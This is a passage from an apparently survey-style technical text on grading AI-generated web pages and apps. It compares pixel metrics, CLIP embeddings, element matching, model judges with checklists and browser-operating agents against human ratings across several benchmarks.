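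The order is still wrong, though. If the second model placed the text 30% of the page's height too low, neither the band where the text should be nor the band where it ended up matches the target, and the average is about 0.50. If the text is off by only a few pixels, so that the letters fall into the gaps between the original letters, the average is about 0.69. SSIM handles the slightly darker background well, scoring it almost exactly 1. But SSIM is often computed on greyscale images, so it can miss a change of hue at the same brightness.

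### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent an image. The usual network for this purpose is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. If *u* and *v* are the embeddings of the two screenshots, the grader computes their cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

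which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Because the network has learned to recognise content in different places, this measure doesn't require the two pages to line up. It would probably put the displaced text above the blank page, since a page of text and an empty page are different kinds of picture.

The drawback is a loss of detail. The common version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a page 1,280 pixels wide to that size reduces a character 16 pixels wide to less than 3 pixels, so a total of $10.00 looks much like a total of $70.00.

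*Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) paints over every text box with the surrounding colours before computing the CLIP score, and evaluates the text separately. The example page contains only text, so this step would turn the correct, displaced and blank pages into the same white rectangle.

### Matching page elements

Si and colleagues introduced the element-based method and a benchmark of 484 real web pages. They collected 127,900 pages through links in C4, a large corpus of web text, and filtered them automatically to 14,000. Two of the researchers then checked 7,000 by hand. The team removed scripts and external files and replaced images with a placeholder, so the targets are static and simpler than the live pages. The benchmark is still used, for instance in *MulFCoder* (2026).

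The elements in this method are blocks of text. Free text-recognition tools gave noisy results on screenshots, so the grader uses the HTML of both pages instead. It gives each piece of text a different colour in the source, takes two extra screenshots, and finds the pixels that changed. This gives the exact wording of each block and a box around it.

The grader then pairs the blocks of the target with those of the artifact. An assignment algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total text similarity, and the grader drops any pair whose similarity is below 0.5. A sentence may be one block on one page and two on the other, so the grader also tries merging neighbouring blocks. Four scores follow:

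- **Block-match** is the total area of the matched blocks on both pages, divided by the total area of all blocks on both pages. Suppose the text blocks in a target screenshot of the expense tracker cover 100 units, and an artifact leaves out a heading of 20 units but reproduces the rest. The score is (80 + 80) / (100 + 80), or 0.89. Invented text lowers it in the same way.
- **Text** is twice the number of shared characters in a pair, divided by the total number of characters in both blocks. "$10.00" and "$70.00" share five characters, so they score 10/12, or 0.83.
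- **Position** is 1 − max(|*x<sub>p</sub>* − *x<sub>q</sub>*|, |*y<sub>p</sub>* − *y<sub>q</sub>*|), where the coordinates are the centres of the two blocks as fractions of the page's width and height.
- **Colour** compares the text colours of a pair with CIEDE2000, a formula that approximates how different two colours look to people.

The grader averages the text, position and colour scores over the matched pairs. On the example page, this finally gets the order right, as the following comparison shows (it treats the text as a single block):

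| Artifact | Matching pixels | Mean absolute error | SSIM | Element matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank page | 95% | 0.05 | 0.75 | Block-match 0, nothing else to score |
| Correct text, 30% of the page too low | 90% | 0.10 | 0.50 | Position 0.70, the rest 1 |
| Correct text, background one step darker | 5% | 0.004 | 1.00 | All 1 |

Element matching also misses some errors because of how its scores are defined. It ignores anything without text, so all four scores could be perfect even if the two bars of the expense tracker's chart were missing. The colour score covers only the text, so a bright red background would not lower it. Size hardly matters either, since a heading at twice the right size still counts as fully matched if it has the same wording and centre. On a page 5,000 pixels long, a vertical error of 50 pixels lowers the score by only 0.01, though it may put a label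 on top of a field. The CLIP score is meant to catch some of these faults, but it is too coarse for the small ones.

Researchers therefore report the measures side by side. *ComUICoder* (2026) reports CLIP, SSIM, the four element scores and Tree BLEU, which measures how many of the small parent-and-child pieces of the reference page's DOM reappear in the artifact. Tree BLEU needs the reference page's code as well as its image, and it penalises a page that looks right but has a different structure.

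### How well the element scores predict human choices

To test their scores, Si and colleagues showed people a reference page and two generated versions and asked which version was closer. One version always came from the baseline, Google's Gemini Pro Vision, and the other from one of ten combinations of model and prompting method. They used 100 reference pages and took the majority choice of five annotators for each comparison. They told annotators to check content first, then layout, then style.

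They then fitted a logistic regression on half of the pages to predict the human choice from the differences in the five scores, and tested it on the other half. It was right on 79.9% of the test comparisons, excluding ties. Always predicting that the baseline would lose would have been nearly as accurate, since the published win, tie and loss rates imply that it lost about 75% of the decided comparisons. The scores were much better at ranking whole systems, with a correlation of 0.975 between the predicted and human win rates, but most of these systems were far apart in quality.

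In the regression, position (0.76) and block-match (0.74) had the largest weights, followed by CLIP (0.49) and colour (0.35). Text similarity had a negative weight (−0.35). Si and colleagues conclude that people attend to the overall layout and colours and neglect the wording, and they argue that human choices therefore shouldn't be the only standard. The negative weight may also arise because most systems had text scores above 94%, which leaves little variation to learn from, and because a page with few matched blocks can still score highly on the text in those blocks.

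A comparison of two models supports their interpretation. WebSight VLM-8B scored much lower on block-match than Design2Code-18B (55.9% against 78.5%) because it tended to invent text, but it was better at colours. People rated the two about equally, with each winning or tying against the baseline on roughly two-thirds of the pages.

Similarity also isn't the same as quality. When annotators compared reference pages with GPT-4V's versions, without knowing which was which, they preferred the design of the generated page in 64% of cases. They didn't agree very well on this question, but the result is still a reason not to treat the target as the best possible page.

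The benchmark's published model scores are out of date, but the low ones still help in understanding CLIP. The best model in the final version of the paper was GPT-4o, with 93.0% for block-match, 98.2% for text, 85.5% for position, 84.1% for colour and 90.4% for CLIP. Idefics2-8B, a small open model, scored 12.3% for block-match and 78.4% for CLIP when asked to revise its own work. A CLIP score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that a page is 80% right, since a page can evidently lose almost all its text and still have a CLIP score within about 12 points of the best model's.

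### Human comparisons from 2026

The most direct comparison of these measures is in Periasami, Wang and Dhingra (2026), in *Vision2Code*. Four people rated 180 pairs of a source image and a model's reconstruction from 0 to 5, and the paper correlates their average rating with each automatic score:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- |
| SSIM | −0.05 |
| PSNR | 0.06 |
| CLIP | 0.44 |
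| Embeddings from Qwen3-VL, a newer model | 0.63 |
| DreamSim, a network for perceptual similarity | 0.69 |
| A vision model with general criteria | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| A vision model with criteria for each type of image | 0.84 to 0.85 |

The pixel-based measures are useless here, probably for the same reason as in the blank-page example, since reconstructions seldom line up exactly. The images are charts, diagrams, documents and 3D scenes, so the exact figures may not carry over to web pages. But web pages also have the large plain areas and small, important details that cause the trouble. *IGenBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for infographics, which mix text and charts. Across 7,096 generated images, SSIM had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the share of factual questions about the image that came out right. Two models with the same CLIP similarity, 0.80, differed by more than 55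 points on those questions. The standard in this comparison is a list of questions, not human ratings.

There is less evidence on user interfaces. In *DOne* (2026), 20 developers and designers compared four systems on 50 real web pages. One system, DCGen, had a reasonable CLIP score but did very poorly with the raters, who penalised local visual faults that barely affect a global score. *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (2026) looks at successive revisions of the same page. The researchers picked 40 pairs of revisions with a clear change in some aspect and computed the similarity with SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP. In 17 of the 40 pairs, the score stayed nearly the same or moved in the opposite direction to the change that people saw. Embedding similarity can still separate a good page from a very bad one, but it is a poor guide to whether the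 latest edit improved the page.

Some benchmarks combine several measures to offset the weaknesses of each. *1D-Bench* (2026) relies mainly on LPIPS, which compares activations inside a neural network and so keeps more local detail than a single embedding. It adds SSIM and cues from text and layout. Twenty annotators ranked pairs of renderings for 50 pages, and their preferences correlated with the difference in the combined score. The benchmark averages this score only over pages that render, so it separately reports the share of pages that render.

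### Asking a model to compare two screenshots

The newer approach is to ask a vision-language model, which can read text and images, how similar the two screenshots are. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *UI2Code^N*, use this approach to train a model that writes pages from screenshots. Their grader is GLM-4.5V, from Zhipu AI, where some of the researchers work. It receives the target, the rendered page and a prompt that asks for a score from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 100 (identical). The criteria in the prompt are layout, colour scheme, typography, spacing and alignment, and fine details such as icons and shadows.

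The verifier has to give the score before the justification, so the justification can't influence the score unless the model reasons before it answers. The prompt in *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* is otherwise similar, but its instructions put the reasoning before the score.

For their benchmark results, Yang and colleagues use a different judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, and count a page as a success if it scores at least 80. They compare this success rate with the older measures on the 484 pages of Design2Code:

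| Model | Block-match | CLIP | DINOv3 (another embedding) | Pages scoring 80 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 87.7 | 89.7% |
| UI2Code^N, fully trained | 88.7 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.7 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.6 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 41.9% |

The first and last models are 3.8 points apart on CLIP and 47.8 points apart on the judge's success rate. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge distinguishes models better, but part of the gap comes from the threshold. If one model scored 78 on every page and another 82, their success rates would be 0% and 100%. The two middle rows are better evidence, because CLIP and block-match give those models nearly the same scores while the judge rates UI2Code^N higher. On a separate set of 80 harder pages, two human annotators also favoured UI2Code^N, preferring it in 63.8%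 of comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4 and preferring Claude in 20%.

Zhang and colleagues observe that scores from different papers are hard to compare across the field, and this is true even when the papers use the same pages. GPT-4o's block-match of 93.0% in the original paper is higher than GPT-5's 89.1% here, yet o4-mini passes only 35.3% of GPT-4o's pages. The CLIP methods also differ, since Yang and colleagues score the full image while Si and colleagues paint over the text first.

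The choice of judge also affects the success rate. Four judges ranked the same four models in the same order, but the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B ranged from 33.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge to 56.6% with GLM-4.5V. A threshold of 80 is evidently stricter with some judges than with others.

On the 80 harder pages, the judge's scores for individual pages had a correlation of 0.65 with the average rating of three people. If a human rating of at least 4 out of 5 counts as good, the judge's verdicts agreed with people on 82.3% of pages, with a recall of 98% and a precision of about 82%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the pages were good, and that the judge also passed roughly two-thirds of the others. Yang and colleagues regard the high recall as desirable in a reward. In a benchmark, however, passing so many of the weaker pages probably makes the success rates too high.

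Judging which of two artifacts is closer to the target avoids having to define what a score of 80 means, but the judge has to notice smaller differences. Without special training, GLM-4.5V agreed with people on only 62% of 100 test cases, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5 agreed on 85%. After further training on 8,500 comparisons labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5V reached 94%. Agreement also depends on the task. When judging a first draft against the target, o4-mini agreed with people on 92% of cases, but the figure was 77% when it had to decide whether a revision had improved a page.

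Yang and colleagues also trained a model using different measures as the reward. CLIP similarity, one of the older measures, made the model worse at reproducing pages. The 0 to 100 scores improved it moderately, and rankings from pairwise comparisons improved it most.

Vision models miss small errors too. Periasami and colleagues took 71 reconstructions that two judges had both rated highly and introduced one deliberate error into each. One judge lowered the relevant part of the score in 65 cases and the other in 68. One overlooked error was a missing bar in a chart, which in the expense tracker would represent a whole category of spending.

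### From a screenshot to a video

A video target adds scrolling, animation and responses to the cursor. Comparing videos frame by frame brings back the displacement problem, now in time as well as space. An animation that starts a tenth of a second late would differ from the target in many frames. *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by turning the target into a checklist of visible properties.

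The benchmark has 175 pages, none of them copied from the web. A model described videos of real websites, other models rewrote each description for a different industry, and five models each built a page from the new description. The best version became the target video. Models also wrote the checklist from the description, with one yes-or-no property per item, such as whether an element exists or a hover animation runs. The researchers deleted every item that the target failed, which left between 32 and 248 items per page.

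To grade an artifact, a program opens it in a browser, scrolls through it, moves the cursor over its elements and records the screen. A judge model receives the recording, the artifact's HTML and the checklist, and marks each item as met or not met. The score is the share of items met. The judge doesn't compare the recording with the target video directly, so an error that no item covers doesn't lower the score. The program follows a fixed script of scrolling and hovering, so it would record the polished tracker's Add button darkening under the cursor but wouldn't enter an expense.

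Dai and colleagues report 96% agreement with human preferences. They sampled 50 targets and asked five interface experts which of two generated pages was closer to the video. They then checked whether the checklist scores favoured the same page as the experts' consensus. The headline figure belongs to one judge, Kimi-K2.5, with both the code and the recording:

| Agreement with experts | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi-K2.5 |
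| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and recording, no checklist | 58% | 58% | 76% |
| Recording only, with checklist | 68% | 84% | 86% |
| Code only, with checklist | 76% | 76% | 78% |
| Code and recording, with checklist | 78% | 86% | 96% |

The checklist clearly helps, adding 20 to 28 points for each judge when the judge has both kinds of evidence. The 96% figure is less certain. It comes from 48 cases out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 87% to 99%, and it is the best result among the combinations the researchers tried. The average of the three judges, 86.7%, is a safer estimate of how the method performs with a judge that wasn't selected for its results. The blank-page problem also recurs in the comparison of code and recording, where a judge that saw only the code could give a high score to an artifact whose errors left the screen empty.

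Kimi-K2.5 also judges the benchmark's main results, where it ranks first with 79.14, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 78.49. When Dai and colleagues repeated the judging three times on a sample, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.48, so its 0.65-point lead could easily be chance even if the judge doesn't favour its own work.

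## Model judges that read source code and screenshots

When there is no target image, as with the expense tracker, a grader can show a model the request, the source code and screenshots, and ask how good the result is. A model that grades from this evidence without operating the artifact is a static judge.

### From an answer to a score

*ArtifactsBench* has 1,825 tasks, from board games and simulations to SVG posters. Its grader handles each answer in four steps:

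1. A program extracts the last piece of HTML or SVG code from the answer.
2. A headless browser opens the code in a window of 1,024 by 768 pixels, and the program takes three screenshots.
3. The judge receives the request, the full answer, the screenshots and a ten-item checklist for that task.
4. The judge gives each item up to 10 points. The total, out of 100, is the score for the task, and a model's overall score is its average over all tasks.

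The Tencent team used two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

The paper describes the timing of the screenshots in two ways. Its description of the pipeline has a script interact with the page, with the three screenshots showing it before, during and after. Its discussion of limitations has the program take them at fixed intervals. Screenshots at fixed intervals would show that an animation moves, but they would not distinguish the plain tracker from the polished one. A script that clicks and types could distinguish them, but only if it filled in the form sensibly.

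### Writing the checklist

A language model, Hunyuan-Turbos, drafts each checklist, and people revise it. The prompt contains a finished example for an online chess game and an instruction to rewrite the first four items for the new request. The other six stay nearly the same for every task: robustness, innovative features, redundant features, engineering quality, visual design and smoothness of interaction. So only about 40 of the 100 points depend on the request. For the expense tracker, the four specific items might cover the sample data, the total, the chart and the rejection of invalid amounts. A tracker that fails the last three of these could in principle still score 70.

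The prompt also calls for items that the judge can check against screenshots, but several items in its own example can't be checked that way. One deducts points if a click gets no feedback within 100 milliseconds, and another if the game state drifts by more than 200 milliseconds between player and server. The judge has to estimate these from the code or guess.

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) uses smaller items. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns each request into a tree with three branches, for the intention behind the request, the page's static elements and its dynamic behaviour. It divides each branch until every leaf is a single property that is either implemented or not. The average tree has about 30 leaves, including 16 static and 11 dynamic ones. Li and colleagues estimate that a person would need about 20 minutes to write a tree, not counting research.

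The generated trees were often good when the request named a well-known application, but vague requests produced some leaves that were too broad or too specific. One request called only for categories, but its tree required one named "Content". For the expense tracker, "the total works" would be too broad for two judges to apply consistently. "Clicking the blue Add button raises the total" would be too specific, because a working tracker with a green button would fail. "Adding a valid expense raises the total by its amount" avoids both problems.

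To get a score for one artifact, Li and colleagues compute the share of leaves it passes in each branch and combine the shares with weights of 1 for intention, 3 for static elements and 2 for dynamic behaviour. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives

score = (*p*<sub>intention</sub> + 3*p*<sub>static</sub> + 2*p*<sub>dynamic</sub>) / 6.

With these weights, a page that contains every visible element but does nothing gets at least half the marks, so the polished tracker would score well.

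A rubric also makes human verdicts more consistent. Li and colleagues had two annotators compare 100 pairs of pages without a rubric and choose the better page or a tie. The annotators agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs, and with the original WebDev Arena voter on only 53%. Using hand-written rubrics on 50 pairs, they agreed with each other on 92%; with generated rubrics, agreement was 90%. When ties are excluded, agreement rose only from 91.3% without a rubric to 95.5% with one, so the rubric seems to have helped mainly with deciding whether a difference was big enough to matter. Both annotators also co-wrote the paper, so other people might apply the same rubrics less consistently.

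Dai and colleagues found that without a checklist, their model judges inflated scores and rated models of quite different quality within a narrow band.

### Scoring one artifact or comparing two

A judge can score each artifact separately or compare two answers to the same request and decide which is better. To compare these methods, Li and colleagues built a set of 654 pairs. They started from 10,501 votes in WebDev Arena and removed duplicates, unsafe or unclear requests, requests that needed little interaction, and pages that didn't deploy. They then sampled 700 pairs and relabelled them with the help of the generated rubrics, dropping 46 in the process. One page is better in 545 of the final pairs, and the other 109 are ties.

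In the main experiment, 17 models used a five-point scale to rate 13 criteria, such as core functionality, error handling, visual consistency and readable code, and the totals decided the verdict. In the pairwise version, the judge rated both artifacts in one response, and a difference of one point or less counted as a tie.

GPT-4.1 was the best model judge in pairwise comparison, agreeing with the expert labels on 70.34% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 70.18%, and human evaluators on 84.56%. When GPT-4.1 scored the artifacts separately, its agreement fell to 60.86%. Li and colleagues report that agreement was over 8 points higher on average with pairwise comparison, and the 17 published results give an average difference of about 10 points.

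Comparison probably helps because, as with a target image, the judge doesn't need a fixed scale. Two different judges usually agreed on more than 75% of pairs when they compared the artifacts directly, but on only about 50% to 65% when they scored each artifact separately.

Much of the difference disappears if the single scores come from yes/no items. Li and colleagues tested eight of the judges with both the five-point scale and the rubric trees. Their average agreement, leaving out ties, was as follows:

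| | Five-point scale | Rubric tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One artifact at a time | 64.4% | 74.1% |
| Two artifacts together | 79.0% | 79.4% |

The yes/no items add almost 10 points when the judge scores one artifact. In the pairwise version of the rubric, the judge chooses the better of two artifacts for each leaf, and the rubric makes almost no difference. Judges also did about as well in pairwise comparison with no criteria at all. The gain for single artifacts may be somewhat inflated, because the annotators had used the same rubrics to label the data. A newly written checklist wouldn't have that advantage.

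More than half of the errors made by GPT-4.1, the best judge, were on ties. Its percentages correspond to 460 correct verdicts on all 654 pairs and 455 on the 545 pairs with a winner, so it recognised only 5 of the 109 ties, and the other 104 account for most of its 194 errors. A judge that never called a tie but got every other pair right would score 83.3%, close to the human figure. GPT-4.1 is still worse than people at picking winners, judging by the 95.5% agreement between annotators with a rubric. But much of the 14-point headline gap comes from its failure to recognise ties, which matters less for a ranking than picking the wrong winner.

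Pairwise verdicts need another step before they can rank models. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), a judge looks at screenshots of two pages without knowing which models made them and picks the better-looking one. If *P* models answer *N* requests, and model *m* beats model *j* on *W<sub>mj</sub>* of them and ties on *T<sub>mj</sub>*, the score of *m* is its average win rate against the others:

score(*m*) = [1/(*P* − 1)] × Σ<sub>*j*≠*m*</sub> (*W<sub>mj</sub>* + 0.5*T<sub>mj</sub>*) / *N*.

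A page that renders beats one that doesn't automatically, and if neither renders, neither model gets credit. If the three trackers were the only entries, the polished one would score 100%, the plain one 50% and the unbuildable one 0%. Those scores are fair for a contest about appearance but a poor guide to which tracker to use. Pairwise comparison also takes more work, since 30 models require 435 comparisons per request instead of 30 separate scores.

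### What the 94.4% measures

*ArtifactsBench* scores artifacts one at a time, yet its best-known result is 94.4% consistency with WebDev Arena. This looks far better than the 70% in *WebDevJudge*, but *ArtifactsBench* is comparing two rankings of models here, not verdicts on individual pages. The measure is the normalised footrule. If model *i* has rank *r<sub>i</sub>* in one list and *s<sub>i</sub>* in the other, then

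consistency = 1 − (|*r*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*r<sub>n</sub>* − *s<sub>n</sub>*|) / *D*,

where *D* is the largest value that the sum can take, about *n*²/2. Identical rankings score 100% and reversed ones 0%, but two unrelated rankings score about a third on average. In a list of 12 models, 94.4% would mean that the rank differences add up to 4, as they do when two pairs of neighbours have swapped places. For comparison, the Tencent team calculated 69.4% for WebBench, which relies on scripted tests.

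A judge can be wrong about many pages and still rank models well, because random errors average out over 1,825 tasks, but errors that favour a particular model still distort the ranking. The team notes, for example, that o3-mini ranks higher with the judge than with voters because the checklist gives points for code qualities, such as extensibility, that voters never see.

The choice of judge also affects how the top models rank. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, gave itself 56.79 and Claude Sonnet 4 55.76. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave Gemini 71.01 and Claude Sonnet 4 78.86, and also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1-0528 ahead of Gemini. The Tencent team attributes such differences to the stronger judge's ability to make finer distinctions. Gemini may also have favoured its own work, though the later release of the same judge scored GPT-5 almost 15 points above Gemini 2.5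 Pro. Scores from different judges aren't comparable, even if the rankings are mostly alike.

In a separate test of individual pages, front-end engineers scored six models' answers to 280 requests. The judge ordered pairs of answers to the same request as the engineers did in up to 90.95% of cases, which is still well above the results in *WebDevJudge*. The six models may have differed more in quality than a typical pair from an arena, where many votes are close. Ties in *WebDevJudge* also lower its figures.

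### Code and screenshots as evidence

Li and colleagues tested five judges that can read images, removing either the code or the screenshot. Averaged over the five, pairwise agreement was 64.5% with both, 63.2% with code alone and 58.1% with the screenshot alone. Removing the code lowered agreement by about 6 points, and removing the screenshot lowered it by about 1. GPT-4.1 scored 66.06% with both in this test but 70.34% in the main results, so the differences are more useful than the absolute scores. When the judges scored artifacts one at a time, they did slightly better with code alone than with both.

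Screenshots helped more in *ArtifactsBench*. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the engineers on 79.06% of pairs from the answer alone, 74.94% from the screenshots alone and 90.95% from both. Adding written descriptions of the screenshots to the answer raised agreement only to 81.74%, so much of the benefit came from the images themselves. It's unclear whether screenshots helped the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It scored 71.34% with several of them, but the paper gives two figures without images, 61.80% and 72.41%.

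Code was more valuable evidence than screenshots in both studies. Their results on screenshots probably differ because of the data. Li and colleagues supplied a single image of the opening page, after removing blank pages and requests with little interaction. An opening screenshot is most useful in those cases, because it reveals when a page fails to draw and shows nearly everything about a page that only has to look good. In ordinary use, without this filtering, a screenshot is likely to be worth more than 1 point.

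### Order and wording

The order in which a model judge sees two artifacts can change its verdict, even when the prompt says to ignore the order. Li and colleagues tested this by having models judge each pair twice, with the artifacts swapped the second time. When asked directly for a winner, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict both times on 83.3% of the pairs. Its verdict favoured whichever artifact came second on another 15.8%, and whichever came first on 0.9%. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-V3 favoured the first artifact on 11.6% of the pairs and the second on 4.3%, but it slightly favoured the second when it used the five-point scale. No fixed correction would therefore work for both models, or even for one model with two prompts.

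The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgements and didn't improve agreement here. GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 70.3% to 68.3% with the five-point scale and hardly changed without it. Li and colleagues found that pairs with conflicting verdicts were no more likely to be real ties than wins or losses. Judging both orders still makes sense when one model's output would otherwise always come first, because then the bias would consistently help or hurt that model.

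The wording of a checklist can also mislead a judge. One rubric required visitors to be able to rate a "Demonstration", and the page labelled the same rating "Presentation". People who knew to look for equivalent functions accepted it, but a language model and an agent that operated the page both rejected it. In another case, the instructions told the judges to accept equivalent features, but DeepSeek-R1 rejected a differently named category that GPT-4.1 accepted. These two cases don't show how common the mistake is.

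A model judge can make the same mistake as a scripted test that looks for `add-expense` and finds `submitBtn`, even though the judge should be able to recognise what a button is for. It might wrongly fail a tracker with the heading "Where your money went" because the checklist says "Spending by category". The best protection is to describe the function in the checklist and leave the label open, unless the request specifies it. Telling the judge to be generous would be riskier, because it may then also accept a total that counts the expenses instead of adding up the amounts.

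### Newer judges

The judges in *WebDevJudge* date from 2024 and 2025. As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat on the same pairs with 2026 models. In the closest study, *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used different data. They collected 6,858 votes from Code Arena in July 2026, left out ties, and kept only votes by people who had spent at least a minute with the two websites.

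Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the voters on 65.6% of the pairs when it read only the code, and on 67.6% when it also saw a screenshot of the landing page. Adding the screenshot made no significant difference for GPT 5.6 Luna. A small model that Chi and colleagues trained on 20,160 earlier votes read only the code and agreed with the voters on 69.7% of the pairs, more than Gemini did with or without the screenshot.

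These figures are well below GPT-4.1's 83.5% on the pairs without ties in *WebDevJudge*, but they don't show that judges have become worse. The standard here is one visitor's vote rather than the judgment of an expert with a rubric. In the test by Li and colleagues, annotators without a rubric agreed with the original voters on only 77.4% of pairs that weren't ties, so a judge that always matched those annotators would score no higher against the votes. Websites by 2026 models may also be closer to each other in quality. Chi and colleagues chose these two judges partly because they are inexpensive, so the strongest models of 2026 could do better.

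A stronger judge can agree more closely with human scores. Lei and colleagues tested three Claude 4.5 models as judges on 200 samples, using a grader that can also run the page. For newly generated sites, the correlation with human scores was 0.93 for Opus, 0.88 for Sonnet and 0.76 for Haiku. The cost per sample was $4.66, $2.34 and $1.02, respectively. At those prices, grading one model on as many tasks as *ArtifactsBench* has would cost about $8,500 with Opus and $1,900 with Haiku, which is why many developers settle for a weaker judge.

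### States out of view and code that never runs

Even a judge that read the source code and screenshots perfectly would make some errors, because they don't contain all the information it needs. The first kind of error involves states that a visitor can reach only by using the artifact, such as the message the expense tracker shows after someone enters a negative amount, or its layout once the list has 40 entries. The source code shows that these states exist, but the judge has to infer how they look. In a game, this applies to nearly everything after the title screen.

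People have the same difficulty. In *WebCoder* (2026), professional annotators with front-end experience compared 160 pairs of web applications from screenshots. Their comments show that they disagreed mainly about interactive requirements, such as whether a filter narrows a list correctly or the application blocks an action that exceeds a limit.

The second kind concerns code that is present but never runs. Suppose a fourth tracker contains the following:

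```html
<form id="expenseForm">
  ...
  <button>Add</button>
</form>

<script>
function addExpense(event) {
  event.preventDefault();
  expenses.push(readForm());
  updateTotal();
  drawChart();
}
document.querySelector("#expense-form")
  ?.addEventListener("submit", addExpense);
</script>
```

The screenshot looks right, and the function does everything the request asks for. But the form's identifier is `expenseForm`, while the script looks for `expense-form`. Because the script uses `?.`, the browser skips the missing form without logging an error. When a visitor clicks Add, the browser reloads the page and the total is $70.00 again.

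A careful reader can spot the mismatch in a dozen lines, but the websites that Chi and colleagues collected average 1,940 lines across about 16 files, and the two identifiers could be in different files. Other faults of this kind include a component that no page ever displays, a transparent layer that intercepts every click, and an update that changes the data without redrawing the chart. Judges that read code tend to pass a function that looks plausible. In WebDevJudge-Unit, a companion set of single tasks, judges that read only code mostly erred by passing features that didn't work.

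Chi and colleagues found the same tendency in games. They collected 412 requirements from conversations in which people had asked an agent to build a game, mostly from players' complaints that something was broken, such as the character falling through a platform. People then checked each requirement against the game. A judge that could inspect the project's code but not play the game correctly labelled 91.0% of the working requirements and only 63.0% of the broken ones. They report the average of the two, 77%, but more than three-quarters of the requirements were broken, so the judge was right on only about 69% of all the requirements.

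## Agents that operate the artifact

An interactive judge operates the running artifact and has a model grade what it observed. If the Add button in an expense tracker isn't connected to anything, the judge can click it and see that the total stays at $70.00, however plausible the code looks. But the judge may fail to operate a page that works, and then report the page as broken.

### Test cases written for an agent

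The usual form of an agent-run test comes from *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which has 101 requests for websites and 647 test cases, with 4 to 11 per request. Each case pairs an operation with an expected result. For a platform where people advertise their skills, one operation is to search for a user with a specific skill, and the expected result is a list of users who have it. GPT-4o drafted the test cases, and two doctoral students revised them until they covered every requirement and nothing else.

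WebVoyager, an existing web-browsing agent, carries out each operation. Lu and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that they chose partly to save money. The agent may interact with the site up to 15 times before it answers "yes", "no" or "partial". The score is

accuracy = (*N*<sub>yes</sub> + 0.5*N*<sub>partial</sub>) / *N*<sub>total</sub>.

For example, the sites that Claude 3.5 Sonnet built with the coding tool Bolt.diy got 22.6% "yes" and 7.6% "partial", for a score of 26.4%. The models are long out of date, but the format is still in use.

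If the agent reaches the 15-action limit without an answer, a second prompt makes it decide from what has happened so far. It should answer "no" if the expected result hasn't occurred. A working search feature that the agent couldn't find within the limit therefore counts as missing.

Claude's sites passed 52.0% of the design cases but only 17.1% of the functional ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that surface features such as colour themes are easier to implement. They are probably also easier to verify, since one screenshot can confirm a background colour, while checking a search feature takes several correct actions.

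### Deciding after every action

WebVoyager looks at the page, acts, then looks again to choose its next action. Zhipu AI uses the same kind of loop in CC-Bench-V2, an internal benchmark described in its model report *GLM-5* (2026). The front-end part has 220 tasks with 949 checklist items. The judge is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with access to a browser and a command line.

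One task asks for a drawing tool with a brush, an eraser and a save button. The first item on its checklist requires that buttons on the left set the brush's colour and thickness, and that dragging the mouse draws on the canvas. Grading it could go as follows:

1. A program builds the project in a container and starts it. If this fails, the agent never sees the project.
2. The agent reads the source code to find the controls and takes a screenshot.
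3. It clicks the red button, drags the mouse across the canvas and takes another screenshot.
4. If a red line has appeared, it tries a different thickness. If nothing has appeared, it can check the terminal for errors or drag again more slowly.
5. Once it has seen enough, it marks the item as passed or failed and moves on to the next.

In the fourth step, the agent can respond to something unexpected and recover from its own mistakes, such as missing the canvas on the first attempt.

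Zhipu AI reports three rates. The build success rate is the share of projects that start and run. The check-item success rate is the share of checklist items that pass, and the instance success rate is the share of projects that pass every item on their list. These are the results for two popular frameworks:

| | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| React: projects that build | 100% | 65.0% | 95.0% |
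| React: items passed | 71.0% | 49.4% | 70.7% |
| React: projects that pass every item | 34.6% | 17.2% | 39.7% |
| Vue: projects that build | 100% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Vue: items passed | 77.1% | 53.8% | 74.3% |
| Vue: projects that pass every item | 32.7% | 24.5% | 46.9% |

The build rates and the pass rates seem to come from different projects, so dividing one by the other is unjustified. The 220 tasks consist of 113 in plain HTML, 58 in React and 49 in Vue, while the build results also cover Svelte and Next.js. The build rates are also all multiples of 5%, and no whole number of projects out of 58 gives 65.0%. A separate set of 20 projects per framework would fit all the build rates, whereas the Vue pass rates fit the 49 tasks (16 out of 49 is 32.7%). GLM-4.7 builds 65% of its React projects and completes 17.2%, but these figures don't show that it completes about 26% of those that build,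 or that failed builds explain much of its distance from GLM-5.

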